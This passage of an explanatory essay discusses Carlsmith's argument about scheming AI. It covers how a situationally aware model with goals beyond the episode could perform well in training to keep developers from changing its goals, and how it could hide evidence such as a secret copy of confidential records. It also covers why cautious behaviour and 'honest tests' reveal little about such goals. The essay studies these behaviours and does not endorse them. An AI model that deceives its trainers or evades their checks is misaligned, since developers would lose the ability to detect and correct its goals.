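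The remedy becomes less reliable once a model has what Carlsmith calls situational awareness, which includes understanding that it is in training and what training rewards. A model that wants gold coins for all time could then turn down the later coins, because accepting them would lead the developer to change the model's goal. It would earn full reward on every test case, as an episode-bound model would.

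Slack from noisy labels would then matter little. The model needs slack only to offset the small amount of reward it loses by planning, so even perfect labels would not expose its goal. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Carlsmith doubts that the strategy would always work, because training might keep changing the model's goals however well it behaved.

The period before a model gains this awareness may be short. Carlsmith notes that language models read about machine learning during pre-training, and he expects assistants that act on a user's computer to learn much about their own situation by default. A disk-space agent might therefore understand its training before a developer shows it any diverging case.

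### What caution reveals about an agent's goals

Developers can't tell from cautious behaviour alone whether an agent has a goal that reaches past the episode, partly because they also ask for caution. Anthropic's constitution for Claude discourages severe or irreversible actions, and OpenAI rewarded a coding model for leaving users' edits alone. An agent could keep archiving installers because it applied such a lesson too broadly, because the reward model happens to score archiving higher, or because the model it was trained from already did this.

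An agent whose goals end with the episode can also have reasons to keep options open. Turner and colleagues' theorem covers impatient agents as well as patient ones, and a user who notices that a file is gone may complain in the same conversation.

Suppose one agent in a hundred has a beyond-episode goal and archives installers 90% of the time, while the other 99 archive them 60% of the time because of their training. Seeing an agent archive the installers raises the chance that it has a beyond-episode goal from 1% to only 1.5%.

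A secret copy of the confidential records would be stronger evidence, because the user had forbidden it and a developer probably would not have rewarded it. But an agent that understood its training would have reason not to make one where the developer could see it.

Carlsmith also discusses "honest tests", which are designed so that the model's best option is to reveal its true goal. These work well on a model whose only goal is reward within the episode, because the developer can offer reward for bad behaviour and see whether the model accepts. If the model has a long-range goal, the developer may not know what to offer, and the model may expect to gain more by waiting.
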